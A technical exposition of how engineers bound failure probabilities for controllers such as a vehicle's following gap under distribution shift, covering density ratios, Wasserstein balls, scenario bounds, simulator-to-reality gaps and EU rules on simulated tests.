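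The engineer has a better basis for choosing M when the deployment consists of known conditions in unknown proportions. For example, weather records can provide a limit on the share of wet days in a city, and the engineer can calculate M from that limit without any runs there. The engineer must still assume that wet runs are alike in both cities, which may be wrong if one has older road surfaces.

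When the list of candidate distributions is finite, the engineer can also choose the nominal distribution that makes M as small as possible. Madhusudanarao and Singh solve this for a finite number of possible situations. Their solution takes the highest probability that any candidate gives each situation, then rescales these values so that they add up to 1. The smallest possible M is the sum of the values before rescaling.

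Suppose that 90% of runs in one city are dry, 9% wet and 1% icy, and that in another city the shares are 50%, 45% and 5%. The higher share for each condition is 90%, 45% and 5%, and these add up to 1.4. Dividing each by 1.4 gives the proportions the engineer should sample, about 64% dry, 32% wet and 4% icy, and 643 runs are then enough for both cities. If the engineer sampled in the first city's proportions instead, M would be 5 rather than 1.4, and 2,301 runs would be needed. Sampling in the adjusted proportions is a mild form of deliberate skewing, which engineers also use to find rare failures.

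A list of distributions can come from the data. Heinlein and colleagues suggest bootstrapping, which means resampling a data set many times and fitting a distribution to each version. The spread of the fitted distributions reflects how uncertain the source is when the data set is small, but not any difference between that source and deployment, since every version is drawn from the same dry runs.

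Erdoğan and Iyengar admit that it is unclear how to compute the Prohorov radius. They propose fitting a parametric distribution and setting r to a quarter of the estimator's breakdown point, the share of corrupted data beyond which the estimate becomes completely unreliable. This is hard to defend as a measure of ambiguity, because the amount of error an estimator can tolerate is unrelated to how much error there is. The breakdown point of the median is 50%, so r would be 12.5% and no guarantee at 1% would be possible. The breakdown point of the mean is zero, so r would be zero, as if there were no ambiguity.

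In practice, M is often a guess, and the guarantee is conditional on it. If M is at most 4, then V is at most 1% with 99% confidence. The 99% accounts for the chance of an unlucky draw of runs, but not for the chance that M is greater than 4. If an engineer is only 90% sure that M is at most 4, the combined confidence may be as low as 89%, and cutting β to one in a billion raises that lower bound only to 90%.

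A guessed M does less harm if the engineer reports the bound on V_P, which does not depend on M. After 1,840 runs, V_P is at most 0.25% with 99% confidence. With the same confidence, V is then at most 0.5% if M is 2, 1% if M is 4 and 2.5% if M is 10. A regulator who doubts the engineer's M can substitute another value without asking for new runs, and can see that the 1% claim is no longer supported if some kind of failure might be more than four times as common on the road as in the sample.

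## Wasserstein ambiguity sets and the choice of radius

Like the Prohorov metric, the Wasserstein distance can describe small errors in every run, which density ratios cannot. It is the least average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another:

W(P, Q) = inf E[ distance between ξ and ξ′ ]

Here ξ follows P, ξ′ follows Q, and the infimum is over all ways of pairing runs from P with runs from Q.

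For example, suppose the needed gap is 20 or 40 metres under P and 21 or 43 metres under Q, with equal probability in each case. Pairing 20 with 21 and 40 with 43 moves half of the probability by 1 metre and half by 3 metres, an average of 2 metres. The opposite pairing averages 21 metres, so the Wasserstein distance is the smaller average, 2 metres. The density-ratio bound M is infinite and the total variation distance is 1, and neither would change if the gaps under Q were 500 metres longer.

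The same property lets us compare a finite sample with a continuous distribution. A recording of 100 runs defines an empirical distribution, which puts 1% probability on each recorded value. A continuous distribution gives those exact values probability zero, so M is infinite however good the data are. But if the true gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 100 metres and the recorded values are 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 99.5, spreading each value's probability evenly over the metre around it moves that probability by only 25 centimetres on average. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (Li, Xu and Zhan, 2024) gives this as the reason for using the Wasserstein distance.

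The Wasserstein distance is an average over runs, so a distance of 2 centimetres allows a shift of 2 centimetres in every run, 2 metres in 1% of runs, or 20 metres in 0.1% of runs.

### From a distance to a violation probability

If the deployment distribution Q lies within a distance r of the nominal distribution P, an engineer can cover the difference by enforcing the requirement with a margin s around every run. The shift then adds at most r/s to the violation probability:

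V_Q ≤ V_P(s) + r/s

V_P(s) is the probability that a nominal run has a failing run within distance s of it. The proof takes three steps:

1. Pair nominal runs with deployment runs so that the average distance within a pair is r (strictly, it may have to be a hair above r).
2. By Markov's inequality, at most a share r/s of the pairs are more than s apart.
3. If a deployment run fails, either its partner is more than s away, or its partner is a nominal run with a failing run within s. The probabilities of these two cases are at most r/s and V_P(s).

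Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025) prove the rule this way in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* and credit the argument to earlier work by Yan, Parise and Bitar, among others.

In the following-gap example, let r be 2 centimetres and s be 1 metre. The engineer takes the largest gap from 459 runs and adds a metre. The shift adds r/s, or 2 percentage points, to the bound, so V is at most 3% with 99% confidence, which is three times the 1% limit. The margin must exceed 2 metres because r/s has to stay below ε. With a margin of 4 metres, the shift adds only half a percentage point, and 919 runs are enough to keep the total within 1%.

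The rule has to allow for a distribution in which 2% of the runs need exactly the gap that the engineer had before adding the margin. If each of those runs needed a metre more, they would all fail, and the average change across all runs would be only 2 centimetres. Most distributions have fewer runs so close to the limit. On the dry roads from earlier, a gap of 46 metres fails on 1% of runs, so the rule gives 3% for a gap of 47 metres. Under the worst distribution within 2 centimetres, about 1.6% of runs would fail at that gap.

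The engineer can get closer to that figure without changing the gap by choosing a different s, since the calculation allows any value. For the same 47 metres, an s of 4 metres gives 1.9% and an s of 10 metres gives 2.7%. A small s makes r/s large, and with a large s, too many harmless runs count as near misses.

The rule is impractical for large shifts. If rain doubles the gap needed in every run, the average needed gap grows by 10 metres, and keeping r/s below 1% requires a margin of more than a kilometre. The margin is this large because a set that allows a 10-metre shift in every run also allows a one-kilometre shift in 1% of runs, and the guarantee has to hold for both.

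### Chance constraints over a ball around the data

Many designers centre the ambiguity set on the empirical distribution of the data rather than on a nominal distribution. Their ambiguous chance constraint, which they call distributionally robust, must hold for every distribution in the Wasserstein ball of radius r around the empirical one. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Hota, Cherukuri and Lygeros, 2018) motivates this constraint by noting that samples may be few and may not come from the true distribution, whereas the scenario approach needs enough samples from the true one.

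The ball contains infinitely many distributions, but checking a fixed design takes only a sum. Imagine an adversary who wants the design to fail more often than ε and may move the recorded runs by r on average. The cheapest plan is to move the runs that are already closest to the unsafe set, which contains every situation in which the design fails. The design therefore satisfies the constraint exactly when

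(1/N) × (sum of the εN smallest distances from recorded runs to the unsafe set) ≥ r

Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann proved this condition for linear requirements in earlier work and build on it in *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2022). Hota and colleagues have an equivalent condition for a broad class of continuous requirements.

Suppose that of 1,000 recorded runs, one needed 80 metres, nine needed 50 and the rest needed less. With ε at 1% and r at 2 centimetres, the ten smallest distances must add up to at least 20 metres. The 80-metre run contributes nothing, because any gap under 80 metres fails on it. The other nine must each contribute about 2.2 metres, so the shortest acceptable gap is about 52.2 metres.

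Finding the best design is harder than checking one. For the speed-dependent gap a + b·v, let z_i = a + b·v_i − ξ_i be the room to spare in run i. If only the needed gap can shift, the run's distance to the unsafe set is z_i, or zero if z_i is negative. The constraint becomes

εN·t − (u₁ + … + u_N) ≥ rN, with u_i ≥ 0 and max(z_i, 0) ≥ t − u_i for every i

where t is a cut-off distance and u_i is the amount by which run i falls short of it. With the best choice of t, the left-hand side equals the sum of the εN smallest distances. The difficulty is the maximum, which makes the problem non-convex. For each run, the solver has to decide whether to protect it or to write it off as a failure, and this takes one yes-or-no variable per run.

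If speeds can shift too, the right-hand side gains a factor that depends on b, and the result is a mixed-integer conic program. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2018) shows that this becomes a mixed-integer linear program under two common measures of distance, the sum of the shifts in the separate quantities and the largest of those shifts. The general problem is NP-hard, and exact solutions quickly take too long to compute as the problem grows.

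The usual remedy is to constrain the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share ε of cases. Here the loss is the number of metres by which the gap is too short, and it is negative when there is room to spare. If the CVaR is at most zero for every distribution in the ball, the chance constraint is satisfied. For a linear requirement, imposing this condition amounts to replacing max(z_i, 0) with z_i, which makes the problem convex and removes the yes-or-no variables.

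In the CVaR version, however, a failed run counts against the others. In the example, the 80-metre run contributes a negative distance that the nine others have to offset, so the shortest acceptable gap rises from 52.2 to 55 metres. If that run had needed 130 metres instead of 80, the CVaR version would require a gap of 60 metres, while the exact answer would still be 52.2. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann describe this as crediting the adversary with fictitious transport savings for runs that already fail.

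The two versions agree if the best design covers every recorded run, or if ε is at most 1/N. Otherwise they can differ by any amount. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann construct a problem that has a solution although its CVaR version almost certainly has none once there are enough data. The same would happen in the gap example if traffic made it impossible to keep a gap of more than 54 metres. Their paper also examines Bonferroni's method, which divides ε among several separate requirements, and ALSO-X, which minimises the expected size of the violation for different limits on the objective. Each of the three methods, including CVaR, outperforms each of the others on some problem.

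A chance constraint treats a gap 30 metres too short the same as one 30 centimetres too short, although the first crash would be far worse. As Hota and colleagues note, CVaR limits the expected size of the violation as well as its frequency, so a designer who cares about severity may want the longer gap.

### Sampling error and shift

A Wasserstein ball around the empirical distribution has to be large enough to contain the deployment distribution. The empirical distribution differs from the sampling distribution because the sample is finite, and the sampling distribution differs from the deployment distribution because conditions differ. A radius at least as large as the sum of these two distances is always enough. More data reduces the sampling error but not the shift between the sampling and deployment distributions.

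How fast the sampling error shrinks depends on the number of dimensions, meaning the number of separate quantities that describe a scenario. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, give the standard result, which *Causal Partial Identification via Conditional Optimal Transport* (2025) restates in full. If the distribution's tails are not too heavy, the expected distance between n samples and their source is at most a constant times

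- n^(−1/2) in one dimension,
- n^(−1/2)·log(1+n) in two dimensions,
- n^(−1/d) in d dimensions, for d of three or more.

In 10 dimensions, halving the radius takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much data. Every part of the space has to be near a sample, and halving the spacing of a 10-dimensional grid multiplies the number of points by 2¹⁰. *Convergence of Adapted Empirical Measures on ℝ^d* (2022) describes the rate as sharp for general distributions, so a better proof would not reduce the data needed. A stretch of traffic with several vehicles and many time steps easily has 100 dimensions, and no recording is long enough to halve the radius in that many dimensions.

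Even in one dimension, the sampling error is large compared with the shifts discussed so far. For the dry-road distribution, the empirical distribution of 1,000 runs is on average about 40 centimetres in Wasserstein distance from the distribution they were drawn from. Reducing this average distance to 2 centimetres takes about 390,000 runs.

Later work avoids the dependence on dimension by relaxing the requirements. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such results. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues showed in 2019 that a radius of order 1/√n is enough in any dimension for linear models and similar structures. Blanchet and colleagues obtained the same order for large samples by requiring only that the ball contain some distribution with the same optimal decision as the true one. In 2023 Gao derived dimension-free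 guarantees for finite samples from a measure of how flexible the class of losses is near the optimum.

Most of these results concern an expected loss that changes gradually with the scenario, but a run either passes or fails. With a gap of 47 metres, a run that needs 46.9 metres passes and one that needs 47.1 fails. The r/s rule replaces this jump in the loss with a slope that rises from 0 to 1 over a margin of distance s, so moving a run by r changes the loss by at most r/s. An engineer who wants to use the newer results for a violation probability first has to accept a similar margin.

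According to Li, Mao and colleagues, most guarantees of this kind also need a radius that shrinks to zero as the data grow, so they protect against overfitting but not against an appreciable shift. In the gap example, an engineer who sets r to the average sampling error gets a radius of 40 centimetres after 1,000 runs and 4 millimetres after ten million. If the deployment distribution is 2 centimetres away, the ball from the larger data set is too small to include it.

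No amount of data from the sampling distribution can repair this, so the radius for the shift has to come from somewhere else.

### Ways to choose the radius

A concentration bound gives a radius at which the ambiguity set contains the sampling distribution with a stated confidence. Li, Xu and Zhan use a bound of the form β = c₁·exp(−c₂·N·r^m), for dimension m ≥ 2 and radius r ≤ 1, which an engineer can solve for r. The resulting radius certifies the sampling error if the engineer knows c₁ and c₂ and the tails are light enough. The dry-road distribution has exponential tails, which are slightly too heavy. *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* (Fournier, 2022) gives explicit constants for the expected distance, so an engineer can at least compute a bound on it, but neither result accounts for the shift between the sampling and deployment distributions.

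Cross-validation usually gives much smaller radii. The engineer splits the runs, designs on one part with several values of r, and keeps the value that does best on the other part. This finds a radius that works well for the sampling distribution, but it certifies very little. The held-out runs come from the same roads as the design runs, so a radius that would have helped in rain looks needlessly cautious. And since the engineer has used the held-out runs to choose the radius, they no longer count as a fresh test. With 30 candidate radii fixed in advance and both limits at 1%, certifying whichever resulting gap passes without a failure would take 797 separate test runs instead of 459.

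With some runs from deployment, the engineer can test whether the two distributions are within r of each other, but passing the test is weak evidence that they are. Even without any shift, the empirical distribution of 459 deployment runs would typically lie almost 60 centimetres from its source, so the test could not distinguish a shift of 2 centimetres from none. It can show that a radius is too small, for instance when the average needed gap has clearly risen by a metre, because the Wasserstein distance is at least the difference between the averages. Certifying a radius of 2 centimetres would take hundreds of thousands of runs, and an engineer who had that many would design from them directly.

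Of these sources, only data from several environments carry information about shifts the engineer has not yet met. Suppose an engineer who samples in one city measures the Wasserstein distance from that city's data to data from each of 20 other cities, picked at random from all those where the vehicle may go on sale. The largest of the 20 distances works like the largest needed gap in 20 runs. By symmetry, the chance that one more random city lies further away is at most 1 in 21. With 99% confidence, at most 21% of all cities lie further away, and lowering that share to 1% would take 459 cities. The 20 distances also have sampling errors, and the result fails if the next city is not a random pick, for example because the company expands into the mountains. Past years can stand in for cities, but letting the radius grow with the age of the data requires an assumption about how fast conditions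 change.

Choosing a radius also means choosing units. If a scenario is only a needed gap, a radius in metres is easy to picture. If it also includes speed, temperature and road friction, someone has to decide how many degrees count as much as a metre, and a different conversion gives a different ball. Li, Xu and Zhan call the radius abstract and hard to translate into real-world values.

Reliable learning under an arbitrary unknown shift is generally impossible, so Li, Mao and colleagues study how to use partial knowledge of the shift. Their bound on the extra loss in deployment has one part that falls as r grows, because the ball comes closer to the deployment distribution, and another that rises, because the design becomes more cautious. If the engineer knows the size of the shift but not its direction, their analysis favours a ball whose radius matches that size. If the direction is known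 but the size may be badly underestimated, robust satisficing, a method with no radius, can do better. The designer sets an acceptable loss, and the method selects the decision whose loss exceeds that level most slowly as the distribution moves away from the data.

An engineer can leave r unspecified, as with M. With a margin of 4 metres, each centimetre of shift adds at most a quarter of a percentage point to V, so it is enough to report that rate together with V_P(s).

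### Scenario bounds with a shift term

Campi and colleagues combine the r/s rule with a scenario bound. They solve a scenario program as usual, then pick a margin s and count the sampled scenarios that have a failing point within s, along with those that lie exactly on the limit of the design. The bound turns this count into an upper limit on V_P(s), and r/s accounts for the shift. The engineer has to supply r, but can try several margins and keep the best result if each gets an equal share of β. This guarantee also applies to ordinary designs made without considering a shift, while a similar earlier one by Yan, Parise and Bitar applies only to designs that enforce the margin around every scenario.

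Campi and colleagues tested the bound on a geometrical problem. They drew 500 random points from a disc of radius 1 and enclosed them in the smallest convex shape. A violation occurs when a new point falls outside the shape. With r = 0.001 and 30 candidate margins, the best margin was 0.023, and the bound on the violation probability was 20.9% at 99.9% confidence. The shift contributed only 4.3 percentage points of this, and sampling contributed the rest. They then looked for damaging shifts within distance r. Moving probability from a band near the disc's edge to the edge itself gave a violation probability of 7.2%, and moving points from just inside the shape to just outside it gave 11.8%. With 2,000 points and r = 0.0001, the bound was 6.6% and the worse of the two shifts gave 3.7%.

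The bound was less than twice what a deliberate attack achieved, which is good for a bound that has to hold for any distribution. The second attack used knowledge of the finished shape, but the guarantee still covers it because the r/s rule holds for all distributions within r at the same time, including one that somebody picks after seeing the design.

*Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (Pantazis, Mignoni and colleagues, 2025) applies this bound to a car park. The manager pools the batteries of parked electric cars and offers them as storage to nearby households that produce their own electricity. Cars leave at uncertain times and take their charge and capacity with them. The manager decides how much energy to trade with a retailer in each of 12 time steps, and a violation occurs if the stored energy goes outside its limits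 in any step. One scenario is a whole day's sequence of losses and capacities, so correlation within the day doesn't invalidate the bound.

The study used synthetic data, with 500, 1,000 or 2,000 scenarios and six slightly perturbed copies to make the schedule more robust. It set the radius r at 0.001 and divided an overall confidence of 99.999% among 30 margins between 0.003 and 0.25. As the margin s grows across that range, the shift term r/s falls from 33% to 0.4%. Pantazis and colleagues then made 40 shifted distributions, scaled them down to fit within the radius, and drew 10,000 samples for each schedule and distribution. The robust schedule's average violation rate stayed below the certified limit at every sample size. A schedule designed without the perturbed copies had a much higher violation rate, which exceeded the limit certified for the robust schedule with 2,000 scenarios.

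This agrees with the theory but is a weak test of it. The limit is supposed to hold for the worst distribution in the ball, while the reported rate is an average over 40 distributions. The shift is also small, since a radius of 0.001 is a hundredth of the standard deviation of the energy loss in a single time step. The simulated losses come from a normal distribution centred on zero, so half of them are negative, although the model defines losses as non-negative. The radius is an assumption, which Pantazis and colleagues suggest calibrating from historical variability and validation data, but they leave that to future work.

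The full algorithm can also run in rounds, adding scenarios or changing a penalty until the certificate reaches a target. It divides the confidence among the 30 margins but not among the rounds, so an engineer who uses several rounds also has to divide it among them, as with any repeated test.

### Whether sampling error needs a ball at all

For sampling error in the following gap, the plain scenario bound works much better than a Wasserstein ball. It also holds in any number of dimensions and needs no radius. With 1,000 dry runs, the largest needed gap averages 75 metres, and V is at most 0.46% with 99% confidence. A ball of radius 40 centimetres around the same runs, with ε at 1%, requires a gap equal to the average of the ten longest gaps plus r/ε, or about 95 metres. This gap is longer even though the limit on V is weaker, at 1% instead of 0.46%. The ball also does not justify 99% confidence,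 because 40 centimetres is only the average sampling error and the actual error is often larger.

The conclusion is the same with a shift of 2 centimetres. The scenario design leaves 0.54 percentage points for the shift, which a margin of 3.7 metres covers, and its average gap is 79 metres. Widening the ball to 42 centimetres instead gives an average gap of 97 metres. It is better to use the scenario bound for the sampling error and the Wasserstein distance only for the shift, as Campi and colleagues do.

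The ball is still useful because, if it contains the deployment distribution, the guarantee holds for every design that satisfies the constraint, even one that the engineer has revised twenty times on the same runs. The exact scenario bound does not allow this. Sample sizes from learning theory do, but for rich designs they can become as impractical as the ball. A ball can also limit an expected value, such as the average amount of fuel that a cautious driver wastes, which a bound on the violation probability does not do.

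## Simulator-generated scenarios and the gap to reality

When a simulator generates the scenarios, the shift between sampling and deployment comes from the difference between the simulator and the road. Engineers can measure parts of this difference by running the same situation in both.

Suppose an engineer simulates a million runs and sets the following gap to the largest gap that any run needed. With 99% confidence, that gap will be too short in at most five of every million new simulated runs. This guarantee holds for the simulator because its runs are independent and come from a single distribution. But the simulator would have produced the same million runs if the real vehicle's brakes were half as strong, so the runs contain no information about how often the gap would be too short on the road.

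### What fidelity means for a guarantee

Let V_sim(θ) and V_real(θ) be the violation probabilities of a controller θ in the simulator and on the road. For a scenario guarantee, the simulator is good enough if V_real(θ) − V_sim(θ) is small for the controller that the engineer will deploy. This is a much weaker requirement than being faithful in the usual sense, which means reproducing reality closely in every respect. Crude graphics don't matter for a vehicle that relies on radar, and if a vehicle always keeps a gap of 46 metres, it doesn't matter if the simulator puts the needed gap at 8 metres instead of 5.

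The same simulator can be accurate for one controller and misleading for another. On the dry roads from earlier, the needed gap follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 metres. Suppose a simulator matches these roads perfectly, except that its drivers never make a full emergency stop, so every needed gap above 40 metres comes out as 40. A gap of 30 metres fails in 5% of runs both in the simulator and on the road. A gap of 40 metres never fails in the simulator but fails in 1.8% of real runs. An engineer who takes the largest of a million simulated gaps will choose 40 metres, which is the shortest gap whose failure rate the simulator gets wrong.

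### Wrong situations and wrong consequences

A simulator can be wrong about which situations occur, such as how often it rains. It can also be wrong about what follows from a situation, because it misrepresents the vehicle's dynamics, its sensors or the behaviour of other drivers. If x is a situation, p(x) its probability and f(x) the probability that the controller fails in it, the gap splits into two sums over all situations:

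V_real − V_sim = Σ (p_real − p_sim)·f_sim + Σ p_real·(f_real − f_sim)

For example, a following gap of 55 metres fails in 0.4% of simulated dry runs and 6.4% of simulated wet ones. With 10% wet runs in the simulator, V_sim is 1%. Suppose 20% of real runs are wet, and 10% of those fail because real tyres grip less well than simulated ones. V_real is then 2.3%. The weather accounts for 0.6 percentage points of the 1.3-point difference, and the tyres for 0.7.

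Weather records are enough to correct the first part of the gap, and a density-ratio bound can cover it without any real runs. Reweighting simulated runs cannot correct the second part, because the simulator computes the wrong outcome even when the situation is specified correctly. Engineers often draw uncertain quantities such as tyre grip at random, which turns some of this error into a choice of sampling distribution. To measure the rest, they have to compare the simulator with reality, for example by recreating recorded situations in it and checking whether the controller fails in the same ones.

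### Bounds that take the gap as given

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, treat a simulator as a random number generator. They run a finished controller n times and record one number per run, such as its cost or whether it failed. If k runs fail, their upper limit on the failure probability is the largest value for which the chance of k or fewer failures is at least δ, the allowed chance of error. With no failures in 459 runs and a δ of 1%, the limit is 1%. The limit doesn't depend on the robot's complexity, so the method works equally well for a walking machine or a mechanical hand.

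The proof assumes that simulated runs are i.i.d. and that the simulator represents the real dynamics exactly. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that this never quite holds, and they calculate the effect of a mismatch. If the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one by at most α, the robust bound is the original bound plus α, as in the total variation rule. For a continuous cost, α limits how much more often real runs exceed any given cost level than simulated runs do. This condition is weaker than a limit on total variation distance because it concerns a single number per run and counts only changes for the worse.

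If an engineer leaves out α, the confidence in the guarantee falls quickly as the difference between simulation and reality grows. Suppose a vehicle's following gap is set from 459 simulated runs, and its violation probability is half a percentage point higher on the road than in simulation. The chance that its violation probability on the road exceeds the 1% limit is then 10% instead of 1%. With a difference of 0.9 points the chance is 63%, and with a full point the violation probability always exceeds the limit.

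In one experiment, Vincent and colleagues fixed the tolerance α and then changed the amount of noise in a simulated robot's starting position. Whenever the change stayed within the tolerance, the robust bounds held at least as often as guaranteed. This confirms the formula, but the experiment used a second simulator setting in place of reality, so it doesn't show how large α is for a physical robot. Vincent and colleagues leave the choice of α to the user and concede that it may be difficult.

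### Measuring the error one step at a time

A direct way to obtain a number is to let the real machine and its model start from the same state, give both the same command, and record how far apart they end up. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, build a complete procedure on this comparison:

1. Send the robot to a random position, give it a random command, and measure the distance between where it is after one time step and where the model predicted it would be.
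2. Repeat this N times and take the largest distance, Λ. This is a scenario program with one variable, so the following-gap formula applies, and a new comparison exceeds Λ with probability at most ε at confidence 1 − (1−ε)^N.
3. Add a random disturbance of size up to Λ to every step of the simulation.
4. Design a controller and test it on random scenarios in this noisier simulator.

They tested this on the Robotarium, a set of small wheeled robots that researchers can operate remotely, and on a four-legged robot. With 95% confidence, the Λ from 600 Robotarium comparisons covers at least 99.5% of new ones, and the Λ from 100 comparisons on the four-legged robot covers at least 97%. A larger set of 2,400 Robotarium comparisons was consistent with the 99.5% figure. The chosen controllers had to succeed in at least 99% of simulated scenarios, again with 95% confidence. On hardware, they avoided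 every obstacle and reached their goals in all 40 runs on the Robotarium and all 10 on the four-legged robot.

The comparisons don't depend on the controller, so the engineer can make them once and then try many designs in simulation. Akella and colleagues tried at least ten designs for each robot. As with any repeated test, ten designs have to share the 5% chance of error, but this only adds simulated runs, raising the number per design from 299 to 528.

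The connection to the hardware is weaker, because Λ bounds the error of a single step and the simulated tasks lasted up to 200 steps. If each step independently had a 99.5% chance of staying within the limit, all 200 would do so only 37% of the time. The robot's steps during a task also come from a different distribution than the random comparisons. Random disturbances tend to cancel, whereas real errors may not. With a limit of 1 centimetre per step, random errors spread evenly in both directions typically leave a robot about 8 centimetres off course after 200 steps, while a constant pull of 1 centimetre to the left leaves it 2 metres off course.

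Akella and colleagues argue only that a controller that does well in the noisier simulator should probably do well on hardware. Their hardware runs are consistent with this, but are modest evidence on their own. At 95% confidence, the failure probability could still be as high as 7% after 40 successes and 26% after 10.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

The engineer can avoid the problem of accumulating errors by comparing whole runs. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines many cheap predictions with a few true measurements. They estimate a controller's average score as

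average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired runs

If the simulator's results are ten points too high on average, so is the first term, and the second term is about −10, which offsets the error. The estimate is therefore right on average however bad the simulator is, though a worse simulator makes it less precise. The method also gives a confidence interval that is valid for any number of runs.

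Their test used a robot arm that had learned to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate. To measure how well it would handle other objects, they collected about 120, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 objects tested both in reality and in simulation, and 700 more in simulation only, the width of the 90% confidence interval for the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, shrank from 0.187 to 0.16. The method needed over a quarter fewer real trials to get an interval this narrow than real testing alone would have. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. For a second controller, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved over 20% of the real trials.

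Badithela and colleagues raised the number of simulated trials to 50,000, but the interval stopped shrinking after about 5,000 because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs. When they restricted the second controller to easy starting positions, the correlation fell to about zero. The differences between real and simulated scores then varied more than the real scores did, so the method no longer helped.

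The guarantee requires every environment, including those that appear only in simulation, to be drawn independently from the real distribution. In the experiment, the extra objects came from a public library of 3D models, which Badithela and colleagues filtered to resemble the real ones. The method corrects for errors in the simulated outcomes, but the paired trials would not reveal a difference between the library and the real collection. It therefore relies on the engineer to make sure the simulated environments match the real distribution.

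### Whether measuring the gap saves any real runs

The simulator would be pointless if measuring its gap to reality took as many real runs as testing the controller directly. Whether it does depends on how often the simulator and reality disagree compared with how often the controller fails.

Suppose an engineer runs 200 scenarios both in the simulator and in reality, scores each run as a pass or a failure, and finds that the two results disagree in 2% of the pairs. If the number of additional simulated runs is practically unlimited, all the uncertainty is in the correction for the simulator's error, which has a standard error of √(0.02/200), or 1 percentage point. If the controller fails in 10% of real runs, an estimate from the 200 real runs alone has a standard error of 2.1 points. Matching the precision of the paired estimate would take 900 real runs, 700 more than the engineer made.

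At a failure rate of 1%, the real runs alone have a standard error of 0.7 points, which is smaller than that of the corrected estimate. The 200 pairs now give only as much precision as 99 real runs, so the engineer would do better to ignore the simulator. In general, the simulator helps only if disagreements are rarer than failures, so a safer controller needs a more accurate simulator. If the simulated and real outcomes disagreed in 0.2% of runs instead of 2%, the 200 pairs would again give as much precision as almost 1,000 real runs.

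A certificate is harder to obtain than an estimate, because the engineer has to prove that the simulator and the road rarely disagree. The real violation probability is at most V_sim plus the probability of a missed failure, meaning a run that passes in the simulator and fails on the road. Showing with 99% confidence that missed failures have a probability of at most 1% takes 459 pairs of simulated and real runs without a missed failure. Testing the controller directly to show the same bound on its violation probability also takes 459 real runs without a failure, so for a controller that hardly ever fails, using the simulator saves no real runs.

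The simulator becomes useful again when the controller fails occasionally. Suppose the controller fails in 0.5% of real runs, and the simulator reproduces nine out of ten of these failures with no false alarms. V_sim is then 0.45%. Under the 1% limit, that leaves about 0.55% for missed failures. Roughly 900 pairs without a missed failure would certify the limit, and the engineer has a 64% chance of getting that result. A direct test that allows for some failures would need more than 2,000 real runs for the same chance of success.

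The real runs can also be reused for more than one controller, as in Akella and colleagues' comparisons, which involved no controller. Whole-run comparisons are harder to reuse because a new controller may drive into situations where the simulator is much less accurate, and the old disagreement rate would then no longer apply.

### Refuting a digital twin

Engineers and doctors use digital twins, simulators that predict how a particular kind of real process would respond to different actions. Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) explain in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* why checking a twin against recorded data can mislead. Such checks are tempting because companies often have a great deal of recorded data and very few controlled comparisons.

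People chose the recorded actions for reasons that the records may omit. For example, human drivers might brake gently when they notice ice that no sensor records. The records would then contain gentle braking mainly on ice and hard braking mainly on good roads. A simulator that left out ice would therefore match the records of hard braking better than a correct simulator of hard braking on all roads. Statisticians call this unmeasured confounding. If some recorded actions differ from the ones in question, even infinite data cannot prove a twin correct without further assumptions, because nobody observes what the actions in question would have led to in those cases.

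The data can still show that a twin is wrong. Suppose drivers braked hard in 80% of recorded situations, those stops averaged 40 metres, and any stop takes between 20 and 100 metres. If drivers had also braked hard in the other 20%, those stops could have averaged anything in that range, so the overall average would be between 36 metres (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 20) and 52 metres (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 100). A twin that predicts an average of 55 metres is wrong, whatever the drivers noticed, but one that predicts 45 could be right or wrong.

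These limits go back to the economist Charles Manski. They become very wide for long sequences of actions, because few recorded cases follow any one sequence. Cornish and colleagues extend them to subgroups whose condition is known at intermediate times. A given sequence may be common in such a subgroup, and the limits are then narrow. Their test assumes that the recorded cases are i.i.d. and that deployment conditions match those in the data.

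They applied it to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. Researchers also use Pulse to train and compare ventilator controllers, according to *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026). The real data were hourly measurements and drug doses over four hours from 11,677 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Cornish and colleagues used 5% of the patients to choose 1,442 hypotheses that a correct twin would satisfy, then tested them on the rest, limiting the chance of even one false rejection to 5%. They rejected 24 of 94 hypotheses about blood chloride and 21 of 94 about sodium. With Manski's original limits, they could reject only 1 of 46 for chloride and 9 of 46 for sodium. Pulse's values were consistently too low for chloride and skin temperature, and too high for sodium and glucose.

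Simple comparisons would have missed some of these mismatches. In two patient groups, the simulated glucose values looked almost equally close to the real ones, but the test rejected the twin in only one group.

When the test rejects a simulator's output, the engineer knows not to trust it. The error matters for a scenario guarantee only if it affects whether the controller fails, and a ventilator controller, for example, may not depend on chloride. Passing the test does not bound the violation probability. For a driving controller, its own test drives are more informative than records of human driving. If the controller acts only on sensor readings that the engineer has logged, no unrecorded factor influences its actions, so there is no confounding.

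### How regulators judge simulations

In the EU, manufacturers can use simulated tests to support an application for approval of a driverless vehicle. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which is still in force, contains the rules for judging whether such tests are credible. Manufacturers must explain their modelling assumptions, check the code, identify the parameters that affect the results most and compare the simulator with reality. They must also estimate the uncertainty in the model's data, parameters and structure, estimate how uncertain this makes the results, and add safety margins where necessary. The approval authority reviews the documents and may carry out physical tests.

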